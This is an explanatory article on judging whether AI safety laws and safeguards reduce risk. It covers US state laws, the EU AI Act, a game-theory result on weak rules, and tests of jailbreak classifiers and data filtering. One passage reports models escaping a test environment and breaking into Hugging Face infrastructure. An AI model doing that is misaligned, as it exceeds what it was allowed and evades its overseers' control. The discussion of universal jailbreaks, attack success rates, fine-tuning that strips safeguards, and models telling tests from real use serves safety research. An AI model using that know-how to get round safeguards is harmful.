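# How regulators and researchers find out which AI safety requirements reduce risk

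## What AI safety requirements are and who writes them

An AI safety requirement is an obligation or recommendation for AI developers to do something for safety, set out in a law, code, standard or company policy. The newest requirements apply to general-purpose AI, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, which write text and code, answer questions and carry out computer tasks in many fields. Governments began working seriously on the subject in 2023, when the Biden administration brokered voluntary safety commitments from large AI companies and the United Kingdom hosted the first international AI Safety Summit. Lawmakers worried about models that could help someone make a biological weapon, run a cyberattack without supervision, or escape their developers' control.

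A requirement is different from the safeguard it calls for. A safeguard is a measure such as a filter that blocks a model's answers about nerve agents, or security controls that protect a model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine what the model produces) from theft. A law can require a safeguard that does not work, and a safeguard can work very well without any law requiring it, so evidence about one is not necessarily evidence about the other.

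Most of the duties fall on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Many of these duties involve finding out what a model can do. In red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail or misbehave, for instance by persuading it to answer requests it would normally refuse. In a third-party audit, people outside the company assess a model or the developer's practices. In a safety framework, a developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it plans to do if it finds them.

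### Company frameworks and the state laws built on them

Safety frameworks began as company policy. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Typically, a developer commits to applying certain safeguards before release if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous capability. In 2025, several companies released new models with additional safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. But under a purely voluntary framework, the company chooses the capability threshold and the safeguards, and can change both.

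California's legislature started from this practice when it wrote SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. In the act's opening findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks but said that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. Governor Newsom signed the act on September 29, 2025. A summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), gives its effective date as January 1, 2026.

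*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the statute in the online archive AGORA, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer, and those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, are "large" frontier developers. Large developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes their approach to ten matters, including capability thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.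 The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading control.

Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can pursue. The law made a voluntary promise enforceable but let each company decide what to promise. It sets no capability threshold and specifies no filter, so a developer with a modest plan can comply more easily than one with an ambitious plan. A developer may also change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

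The remaining duties in SB 53 mostly concern disclosure. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, and a large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The definition of such an incident is narrow, and its clause on stolen model weights covers only thefts that result in death or bodily injury. The act bars retaliation against staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report serious dangers or violations, and large developers must give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel.

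New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act while objecting that its obligations were broad and not specific enough. On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law. The amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains that large developers will have to publish and follow frameworks and report safety incidents. The requirements take effect on January 1, 2027.

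Illinois went further than either. An early version of SB 53 had required independent audits from 2030, but the bill's sponsors dropped that clause to meet opposition, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Illinois put audits into law. Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making his state the third with a frontier AI law and the first to require a yearly third-party audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, point out. (California returned to the subject in the autumn with laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors.)

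Much of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats California's text word for word, but the audit clause is new. A large developer must hire an auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Illinois also shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit duties start a year later.

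The Illinois auditor must determine whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's section on frameworks and disclosure. The auditor also reviews internal controls and may recommend improvements to compliance. The clause does not require the auditor to assess whether following the framework faithfully makes a catastrophe less likely.

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, including by red-teaming, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission's power to fine providers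 of general-purpose models began a year later. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that adds detail to Article 55. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories agree to write a framework much like the ones companies already had, report on each model, get outside evaluations in many cases, and submit a first report of a serious incident within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign have the same duties under the Act and must show compliance another way.

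### The White House accord

The United States has no federal statute of this kind, but President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers: internal controls that monitor models in training and deployment and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to systems; an internal team that checks those controls and fixes faults; an independent external auditor; and an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, and its only reference to legislation is a suggestion that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) quotes Trump's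 description of the accord as "morally binding" and reports critics' doubts about how strict and clear the controls are.

Officials met the accord's signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) on December 3 and agreed on deadlines with them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due on January 31, 2027, so the companies may hire auditors before the standards are ready. The companies will also aim to have their board committees meet by that date. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*, a Brazilian newspaper report, says that the signatories stressed the need to develop standards for auditing internal safety controls and agreed to coordinate through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

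On paper, the accord's auditor makes a more thorough check than the auditor in Illinois. The job is to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection operate properly, which is closer to checking whether a safeguard works. But a company can ignore the accord's auditor without breaking the law.

### Three kinds of requirement

The requirements in these texts work in quite different ways, and showing whether they reduce risk takes different kinds of evidence. It helps to sort them by what they change most directly.

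- **Hazard-reducing requirements** call for a safeguard that makes a harmful event less likely or less severe, such as an output filter or security for model weights.
- **Information-producing requirements** call for tests, reports or audits. A test prevents nothing on its own; somebody has to learn from it and then act differently.
- **Organisational requirements** change who decides and who can speak up. A board committee on safety and a ban on retaliation against whistleblowers both belong here.

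The three kinds of requirement overlap. An audit produces information, but a developer that expects one may also tighten its security beforehand. A safety framework usually contains all three kinds, so the question of whether frameworks work is usually hard to answer until someone specifies which part.

| Source | Force in December 2026 | Hazard-reducing | Information-producing | Organisational |
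|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding; duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Risk mitigation, cybersecurity | Evaluation, red-teaming, incident reports | Whistleblower protection |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to show compliance with the Act | Safety and security measures | Model reports, outside evaluation | Assigned responsibility for risk |
| California SB 53 | Binding since January 1, 2026 | Mitigations and weight security, as the developer's framework describes them | Transparency reports, incident reports in 15 days | Internal governance, whistleblower protection |
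| New York RAISE Act | Signed; binding from January 1, 2027 | As the developer's framework describes them | Disclosures, incident reports | Internal governance |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; in effect from January 1, 2027, frameworks and audits from 2028 | As in California | As in California, plus yearly audits; incident reports in 72 hours | As in California |
| Company frameworks | Voluntary unless a law makes them binding | Safeguards tied to capability thresholds | Capability tests | Rules for release decisions |
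| White House accord | Voluntary; first deadline December 31, 2026 | Controls against hacking and unintended access | External auditor | Internal team, board committee |

American state AI safety laws are mostly about information, and few of their requirements are directly about reducing hazards. Of the ten matters that a developer's framework must cover in California, only two, mitigations and the security of unreleased weights, are squarely about safeguards. Most of the others concern assessment, review or governance. Even for mitigations and weight security, the statute requires the developer to describe its approach and follow it, but lets the developer choose the safeguards.

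The federal dispute over state AI laws is also now mainly about information requirements. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, but Congress has passed no statute that overrides them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. On November 19 one of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed softening that clause so that state laws with stronger protections would survive. The full text of the new version is not yet public, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027,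 so the state laws look safer than they did in the summer, but it is still unclear what a federal law would preserve.

### Rules ahead of the evidence

A legally binding requirement does not necessarily reduce harm. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench interventions that do not work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. They add that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use. In a foreword to their report, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, called the world's risk management frameworks "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps", though this is his own judgement rather than one of the report's findings.

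It is too early to judge the outcomes of the new laws. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce yearly incident reports starting January 1, 2027, but outside researchers will see only anonymised totals, because the individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. New York's duties begin the same day. The Illinois audit duty begins in 2028, and that state's first incident report is due by January 1, 2029. More time will only partly help, because the catastrophes defined in the three state laws are so rare that several years could pass without one even if the rules did nothing.

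## What it means for a requirement to work

If California gets through 2027 without a catastrophe, SB 53 may have prevented one, or none may have been on the way. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to compare the California that exists with a California that never passed the law and is otherwise the same. The effectiveness of a requirement is the difference in harm between two such worlds:

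effectiveness = expected harm without the requirement − expected harm with it

Expected harm is the average harm across all the ways events could turn out, weighted by how likely each is. For rare disasters, it can be very different from the harm that actually happens. A rule that cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1% halves the risk, but most years would pass without a disaster with or without the rule, so its effect would be hard to notice.

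Researchers can observe only one of the two worlds, so they have to estimate the other, and they can easily get it wrong. The world without SB 53 would still include some voluntary safety work, since the major developers were publishing frameworks before the law passed. But the year before the law isn't a reliable guide to that world, because a developer under pressure from competitors might have dropped its framework in 2026 if the law had allowed it. In that case the law had an effect even though the number of published frameworks stayed the same.

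Evidence of compliance, efficacy or assurance is often mistaken for evidence of effectiveness. Suppose a law requires developers to fit a filter that blocks answers about nerve agents. An inspector may find that every developer has fitted one and filed the right documents, which shows compliance. A laboratory may find that the filter blocks 90% of forbidden requests in tests, which shows efficacy, a property of the filter and not of the law. An auditor may then check the laboratory's work and confirm the 90%. This provides assurance, because people have better grounds to trust the figure, but the filter blocks no more requests than before. All three results could be excellent even if the law had no effect, for instance because every developer was already using the same filter before the law passed.

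### From a good filter to a smaller risk

For a requirement that calls for a safeguard, effectiveness depends on four quantities:

reduction in risk = share of the risk covered × additional adoption × efficacy in the field × (1 − share displaced)

The share of the risk covered is the part that comes from developers and uses the rule applies to. A duty that applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million leaves out whatever risk smaller companies create. Additional adoption is the share of covered developers who use the safeguard only because of the rule. Efficacy in the field is how much of the harm the safeguard stops in real use, where people try things the testers didn't think of. The share displaced is the part of the harm stopped by the safeguard that then happens another way, such as when someone blocked by a filter switches to a model the law doesn't cover.

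Invented figures for the nerve agent filter show how to calculate the reduction in risk. Suppose the law covers 80% of the risk. With the law, 90% of covered developers use the filter, and without it 60% would, so the law raises adoption by 30 percentage points. The filter stopped 90% of cases in the laboratory but stops half of the harm in the field. The law therefore reduces risk by 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.12, or 12% of the risk that would exist if nobody used the filter. If a quarter of the prevented harm moves elsewhere, the net reduction is 9%.

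Voluntary adoption before the law contributed more to the drop from 90% to 9% than the filter's poorer performance in the field did. The reduction before displacement would rise from 12% to about 22% if the filter worked as well in the field as in the laboratory, and to 36% if instead no developer had used the filter before the law. A legislature that turns existing company practice into law, as California's largely did, should therefore expect a modest effect at first, however good the practice is. The law may matter more later if companies would otherwise have given up the practice.

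The reported reduction in risk also depends on the baseline. In the example, 60% of covered developers were using the filter voluntarily, so the risk without the law had already fallen to 76% of its original level (assuming that nobody outside the law's reach used the filter). The law reduces that remaining risk by about 16%, before accounting for displacement. Both figures are correct, and a study that reports only one should state its baseline.

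Multiplying averages like this can mislead when developers differ. Suppose the law covers ten developers and three adopt the filter because of it. If those three account for only a tenth of the covered risk, the reduction is 4%, not 12%. They may also install the filter grudgingly and maintain it badly, in which case the field efficacy measured among volunteers is too high for them. The calculation can also underestimate the reduction, because the developers who adopt the filter only when a law forces them to may be the most dangerous.

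### Requirements that only produce information

A duty to test a model or report an incident contains no safeguard, so additional adoption and field efficacy don't apply to it directly. A longer chain takes their place:

reduction in risk = share of the risk covered × chance of revealing a danger that people would otherwise have missed × chance that someone acts on it × efficacy of what they do

Suppose a testing duty covers 80% of the risk and has a 50% chance of revealing a danger that the developer had missed. Someone acts on 40% of these discoveries, and acting removes half of the risk from that danger. The duty then reduces total risk by 8%. The reduction would be 20% if someone acted on every discovery, and zero if nobody acted on any, however good the tests were.

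In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI disclosed the incident to the European Commission's AI Office as well as to the public. The disclosure to the Office affected safety only if it led the Office, OpenAI or somebody else to do something they would not have done based on the public account alone. Similarly, an audit that finds a developer's claims accurate adds assurance, which reduces harm if somebody would have made a worse decision without it.

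An estimate of how much a testing requirement reduces risk should include two further effects. A developer that knows it must publish its test results may fix a problem before the test, and the results won't show this benefit. A test can also increase risk if it misses a dangerous capability and the developer then releases a model it would otherwise have held back.

### How a rule can make a product less safe

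The calculations so far assume that companies outside a rule's reach carry on as before, or at worst cause some of the harm the rule displaces. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) found that when such a company responds to the rule, the product can end up less safe than with no rule. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the work in 2026.

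In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares AI companies to restaurants and their suppliers. If a law makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers, the suppliers have a reason to relax their own checks. The supplier is the company that makes a general-purpose model, and the restaurant is a company that builds an application on it, such as a tool that summarises doctors' notes.

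In the first version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues set out a simple case that a reader can solve by hand. Safety is a single number, and the two firms play in a fixed order:

1. The regulator announces a floor, a minimum level of safety. Here it applies only to the application company, and so to the finished product.
2. The model maker brings the model to some level of safety. Reaching level *x* costs it *x*².
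3. The application company raises the level further, and adding *y* costs it *y*². It can also walk away, in which case neither firm earns anything.
4. The product earns revenue equal to its final level of safety, and the firms split the revenue evenly.

When there is no rule, the application company adds safety until the next unit would cost more than half a unit of revenue, because it keeps half of each extra unit of revenue. It stops at 0.25, whatever the model maker has done. The model maker has the same costs and the same share of revenue, so it also contributes 0.25. The finished product's safety level is 0.50, and each firm makes a profit of 0.1875.

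Now the regulator sets a floor of 0.49, which the firms already clear. The product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49, because the floor lets the model maker leave all the safety spending to the application company. If the model maker spends nothing on safety, the application company must supply the whole 0.49 itself or leave the market. Supplying it costs 0.2401 and brings in 0.245, so the application company complies and makes a profit of about 0.005. The model maker collects 0.245 at no cost, more than the 0.1875 it made before, so spending nothing is its best choice.

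By the same arithmetic, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe, and lower floors in that range do more harm. A floor just above 0.375 reduces the product's safety by almost a quarter. If the floor is below 0.375, the model maker does better by carrying on as before. The table adds two stricter rules to the cases above, and the row for a floor of 0.60 uses the same formulas.

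| Rule | Model maker supplies | Application company adds | Finished product | Model maker's profit | Application company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Floor of 0.49 on the application company | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Floor of 0.60 on the application company | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Floors of 0.50 on the model maker and 1.00 on the application company | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

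Under the floor of 0.49, an inspector would correctly find that the application company complied fully and nearly doubled its own contribution to safety. But the model maker would have cut its contribution by 0.25, more than the 0.24 the company added.

A floor of 0.60 raises safety, but the model maker supplies just enough to keep its partner in business and takes all the profit. With suitable floors on both firms, safety doubles and both earn more than with no rule. The firms could not have reached this outcome through a private promise, because the model maker knows that the application company, which moves last, would add only 0.25 whatever it had promised. Laufer and colleagues call such a rule a commitment device and suggest that this may be partly why some companies ask for regulation.

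Both versions of the paper also study a fuller game where the firms invest in performance as well as safety. For costs of this general shape, the later version proves that some weak safety floor on the application company will backfire whenever both firms would invest in both safety and performance without a rule. The effect persisted in a simulation of 49,686 games where the firms could bargain over the revenue split after hearing of the rule. In the paper's model, a rule on the model maker alone never backfires, but rules on both firms can if they fall mainly on the application company.

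How much of this applies to actual AI companies depends on the game's assumptions, and the most doubtful seems to be that a safer product earns more. If customers paid nothing for safety, neither firm would supply any without a rule, and a floor could not make things worse. Arbel (2026) recalls in *Catalytic Regulation* that Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive edge, at a time when the industry's wisdom was that "Safety doesn't sell." AI customers have reason to pay for a clinical tool that makes fewer mistakes, but much less reason to pay for protection against a biological weapon, which would mostly hurt people who never bought the product. So the finding that a floor can backfire is probably a better guide to ordinary product safety than to the catastrophes in the state laws.

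In the game, the application company can also pay to make up for anything the model maker leaves out. Laufer points out that in practice, a downstream company can't easily identify the vulnerabilities it inherits from the base model. If it can't repair them, the model maker's neglect does more damage than in the game. Alternatively, the application company may refuse to build on a neglected model, which would give the model maker a reason to keep its standards up. The game also assumes that firms know each other's costs and that the regulator punishes every violation, and the paper has no data on actual firms. Laufer says that the game does not measure the effect of any existing law.

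"Weak" is also used narrowly here, to describe a floor at or below the level of safety that the firms would have reached anyway. Michael Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, uses the word for light-touch laws in general, as opposed to an international ban on building superintelligent AI. A law can be weak in his sense and still require more than developers would do on their own, and the game gives no reason to expect such a law to backfire. The game also isn't evidence against the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which place their duties on the companies that train the models. It raises more concern about rules that apply only to particular uses of AI.

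### How software engineers met the same question

Engineers who build software for aircraft, cars and railways had faced the problem a decade earlier. Their software can kill people if it fails, and they usually argue that it is fit for use because it conforms to a standard. The main aviation standard, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software, such as reviewing the requirements and testing the code thoroughly. Aviation software has an excellent safety record, but Graydon and Holloway (2015) pointed out in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether the standards work. They argued that relying on a standard without knowing whether it works is an experiment, and an unplanned one if nobody collects the data. The two NASA researchers had organised a workshop on the question in Newcastle upon Tyne on May 13, 2014.

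The participants saw several reasons why an experiment that counted failures under different standards would not settle much. Serious accidents are too rare for the counts to be very informative. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) explains why counting the faults found before release is no better. Software this critical should have no faults left by its final checks, and finding any would cast serious doubt on how the developer had built it. The count could be zero under both an excellent standard and a useless one.

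Even if software built to a standard clearly failed less often, it would be hard to show that the standard was the reason. Careful developers may both follow the standard and build safe software, so the good record could be due to their care. McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, added that a project's result also depends on its engineers, managers, tools and budget, and that companies interpret the same standard very differently. Defect counts are also hard to compare, because companies keep their logs private and one company may log every defect while another logs only those it finds after the first round of testing.

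The participants also had no agreed definition of success. Graydon and Holloway sorted their ideas about how a standard might work into four groups. It might limit how uncertain people are about the software's behaviour, or make certain known mistakes less likely. It might make developers more competent, or keep incompetent ones out of the business. Or it might give certifiers the leverage to insist on a safer design. Several participants thought that the best teams would go on building acceptably safe software if the standards disappeared. If they are right, additional adoption, in the terms used above, is close to zero among those teams. Any effect the standards have must then come from weaker teams, and a study of the industry's leaders would miss it.

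Graydon and Holloway also distinguished safety from correctness, which is whether software does what its specification says. Much of DO-178C is about correctness. But a car radio that gets louder as the car speeds up can match its specification and still be dangerous, because it needs a data link to the engine controls, and an attacker might use that link to reach the brakes. Similarly, the auditor in Illinois will compare a developer's conduct with the developer's own framework, and that conduct could match the framework and still be dangerous.

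Since failures were out of reach, Rushby and colleagues proposed to measure confidence that the software has no dangerous faults at all. Call the probability of this *p*, and let *q* be the chance that faulty software fails on any one flight. Then:

probability of no failure in *n* flights = *p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)^*n*

The second term shrinks towards zero as the number of flights grows, but the first does not. If the checks justify a *p* of 0.99, the chance that the software never fails in the life of the fleet is at least 99%. This would explain how certifiers can reasonably approve an aircraft for tens of millions of flights after perhaps a thousand test flights. They also don't need to be sure about all of those flights at once. Rushby and colleagues calculated that when *p* is above 0.9, a record without failures supports a good prediction for a total of about ten times as many flights.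 A thousand test flights are then enough for the first 10,000, and if those pass without a failure, they are enough for the first 100,000.

To find out what *p* a standard can deliver, they suggested asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that had met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of the kind of flaw those objectives address. They also wanted to count the systems in service that had never failed in that way, and admitted that both approaches have weaknesses.

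Developers of large language models can't use this argument as it stands, because it requires a high *p*, and red-teamers regularly find prompts that get past a model's safeguards. If *p* is zero, only the second term is left. If *q* is one in a million, the chance of a million uses without a failure is about 37%, and the chance of ten million without a failure is about one in 22,000.

McDermid's proposal is less demanding and may transfer better to AI. Standards like DO-178C have levels, with more objectives for more dangerous software, and he suggested testing whether the higher levels reduce uncertainty more than the lower ones. Experts could first judge this on paper by setting out the argument behind each level. If that looked promising, experiments with students and then studies of company data could follow. He suspected that some standards, including one for railway software, would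 fail this test. Researchers could test AI companies' frameworks in the same way, since they call for stronger safeguards as models become more capable.

Both proposals measure assurance, which can rise without any change to the software. Graydon and Holloway mention critics who say that the Common Criteria, a standard for evaluating computer security, has had little apparent effect on the number of known vulnerabilities. Neither proposal includes a comparison with what would happen without the standard. The proposals can show whether a certifier who relies on the standard has good grounds to approve a system, which prevents harm when the certifier would otherwise have approved a bad one.

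A more modest approach is to check the conditions a standard needs in order to work. One is that assessors can judge what developers give them. Holloway and Johnson (2014), in *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence*, wanted to know whether regulators could do this under standards that let developers choose their own methods and argue that the result is safe. They proposed a survey of regulators' training and daily work, followed by small experiments in which regulators would compare stronger and weaker arguments for the same conclusion, but they thought it very unlikely that enough regulators would take part. The check would suit American AI law because the state laws let each developer write its own framework. Passing it would not show that a requirement works, since another condition might still fail, but a requirement is unlikely to improve safety much if regulators can't tell a good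 framework from a bad one.

Graydon and Holloway's first suggestion was that the committees that write standards should define what it would mean for a standard to work. The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, is presented as guidance to "help avoid" risk, a claim no study could refute. They also suggested that a trusted broker collect companies' defect data, remove the names and pass the data on to researchers. Finally, they asked companies to let some engineers serve as experimental subjects during working hours, much as companies already let engineers review papers.

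## Testing safeguards directly

How well a safeguard works is the easiest to measure of the factors that determine how much a requirement reduces risk, because researchers can test it in a laboratory without waiting for a law or an accident. The most common method is to run the same AI system with and without the safeguard and compare how often it produces something harmful.

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, used this method on its classifiers, which are separate models that read what goes into or comes out of a chatbot and block anything that looks dangerous. Sharma and colleagues took a random sample of the prompts that red-teamers had written and tried them on several versions of the system. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training, and about 14% of the time against one that the company had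 trained to be harmless. A classifier on the input cut the rate to 2%, and adding another on the output cut it to 0.5%. The efficacy of a safeguard follows from two such rates:

efficacy = 1 − (success rate with the safeguard ÷ success rate without it)

The two classifiers together have an efficacy of about 96% when added to the trained model. By the same formula, safety training alone has an efficacy of about 13%. That figure is probably too low for ordinary users who ask a dangerous question outright, because the prompts came from people who were trying hard to get past the safeguards.

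### The choices behind the percentage

A safeguard that works against one harm may fail against another, so a tester first has to choose a harm. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that removing texts about dangerous biology from the training data kept a model from learning the subject. They also tested another team's models, which had been trained on data without toxic and otherwise harmful text, and found that these were not consistently harder to corrupt than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model learns from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as being abusive.

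For the worst harms, the tester also needs a substitute test, because it would be unacceptable to have volunteers try to build a weapon to see whether a filter stops them. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless biology related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so a model that had lost all the relevant knowledge could still do quite well. The researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868, and ran a separate test that scored each answer without showing the model the alternatives.

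The success rate also depends on how often the attackers can try. In an update to their report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, noted that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt has the same chance *s* of success and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*

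If an attack has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, its chance of succeeding on each attempt, *s*, is about 6.7%. Over a hundred attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 99.9%. A developer could accurately say that the same safeguard fails 7% of the time, half the time or nearly always. A success rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports the number of attempts.

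A filter that refuses every request stops all the dangerous ones but is useless. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that Anthropic's earlier classifiers refused 0.38% of real users' traffic and needed 23% more computing power, which made them hard to deploy. A later version flagged 0.05%. Because dangerous requests are rare, even that rate can mean that nearly all flagged requests are harmless. If one request in 100,000 were dangerous, a million requests would include ten dangerous ones, and the filter would flag about 500. To compare protection fairly, testers should hold the refusal rate constant. When Cunningham and colleagues compared two designs, they set both to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of conversations.

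### Removing hazardous material from training data

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't rely on a filter around the model, because anyone can download the model and run it without the filter. The safeguard has to be inside the model, and people can weaken it by training the model further. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to know whether a model would withstand this training for longer if it had never learned the dangerous material.

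The researchers trained several models from scratch with the same design and the same amount of text, so the models differed mainly in how that text was filtered. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. To imitate an attacker, the researchers then trained each model for up to 10,000 steps on text related to biological threats. The filtered models still did poorly on the biology questions, whereas safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within several hundred steps. One of those added safeguards failed quickly even when the researchers retrained the model on harmless text, so a company could remove it by accident while adapting a model for ordinary use.

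The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

This is unusually good evidence about a safeguard, because the researchers built models with and without it and released both versions for others to check. But their models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and weaker than other open models of that size. The attack was also modest in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps of training could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think suitable training text would be harder to get, since WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on its data and questions. No defence in the study withstood the strongest attack the researchers tried.

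Developers already use tests like this when deciding whether to release a model. Bengio and colleagues mention that OpenAI retrained its own open-weight models as an attacker would and reported that the retrained models did not reach its threshold for high capability.

### Putting filters around the model

Cunningham and colleagues tested successive designs of Anthropic's classifiers by asking people to break them. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get a model to answer most of a set of dangerous questions. The set had eight questions, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted as harmful if its score for detail was at least half that of the answer from a model without safeguards. The researchers recorded a high-risk vulnerability whenever one method got harmful answers to at least six of the eight questions.

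| Design | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| One classifier that reads the question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| Cheaper version with two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |

The rate fell by half, but the counts are very small. If the first two designs were equally vulnerable and every query were an independent attempt, a result at least this favourable to the newer design would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The real uncertainty is larger, because one tester may send thousands of related queries. The two designs also protected different models, though Cunningham and colleagues do not believe this affected the comparison much. The test of the two-stage version used different questions and a different reward system.

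The final design also reads the model's internal signals while it writes. After more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester had found a method that got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. This is encouraging, but testers in the reward programme had also found no such method against the two-stage version, and expert attackers outside the programme later found one, with substantial effort and automated tools.

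Counting successful attacks may also overstate the harm, because an attack can make the model less competent. Claude Opus 4 normally answers 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but its score fell to 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that Cunningham and colleagues tried. The large difference between the two attacks worried them because it suggests that attackers could find methods that weaken the model even less.

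### Measuring how long a safeguard lasts

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures a safeguard by how long an expert needs to defeat it. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. Experts needed 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the later system. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the Institute says the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. He attributes the increase to companies' investment in classifiers and training rather than to more capable models. The Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

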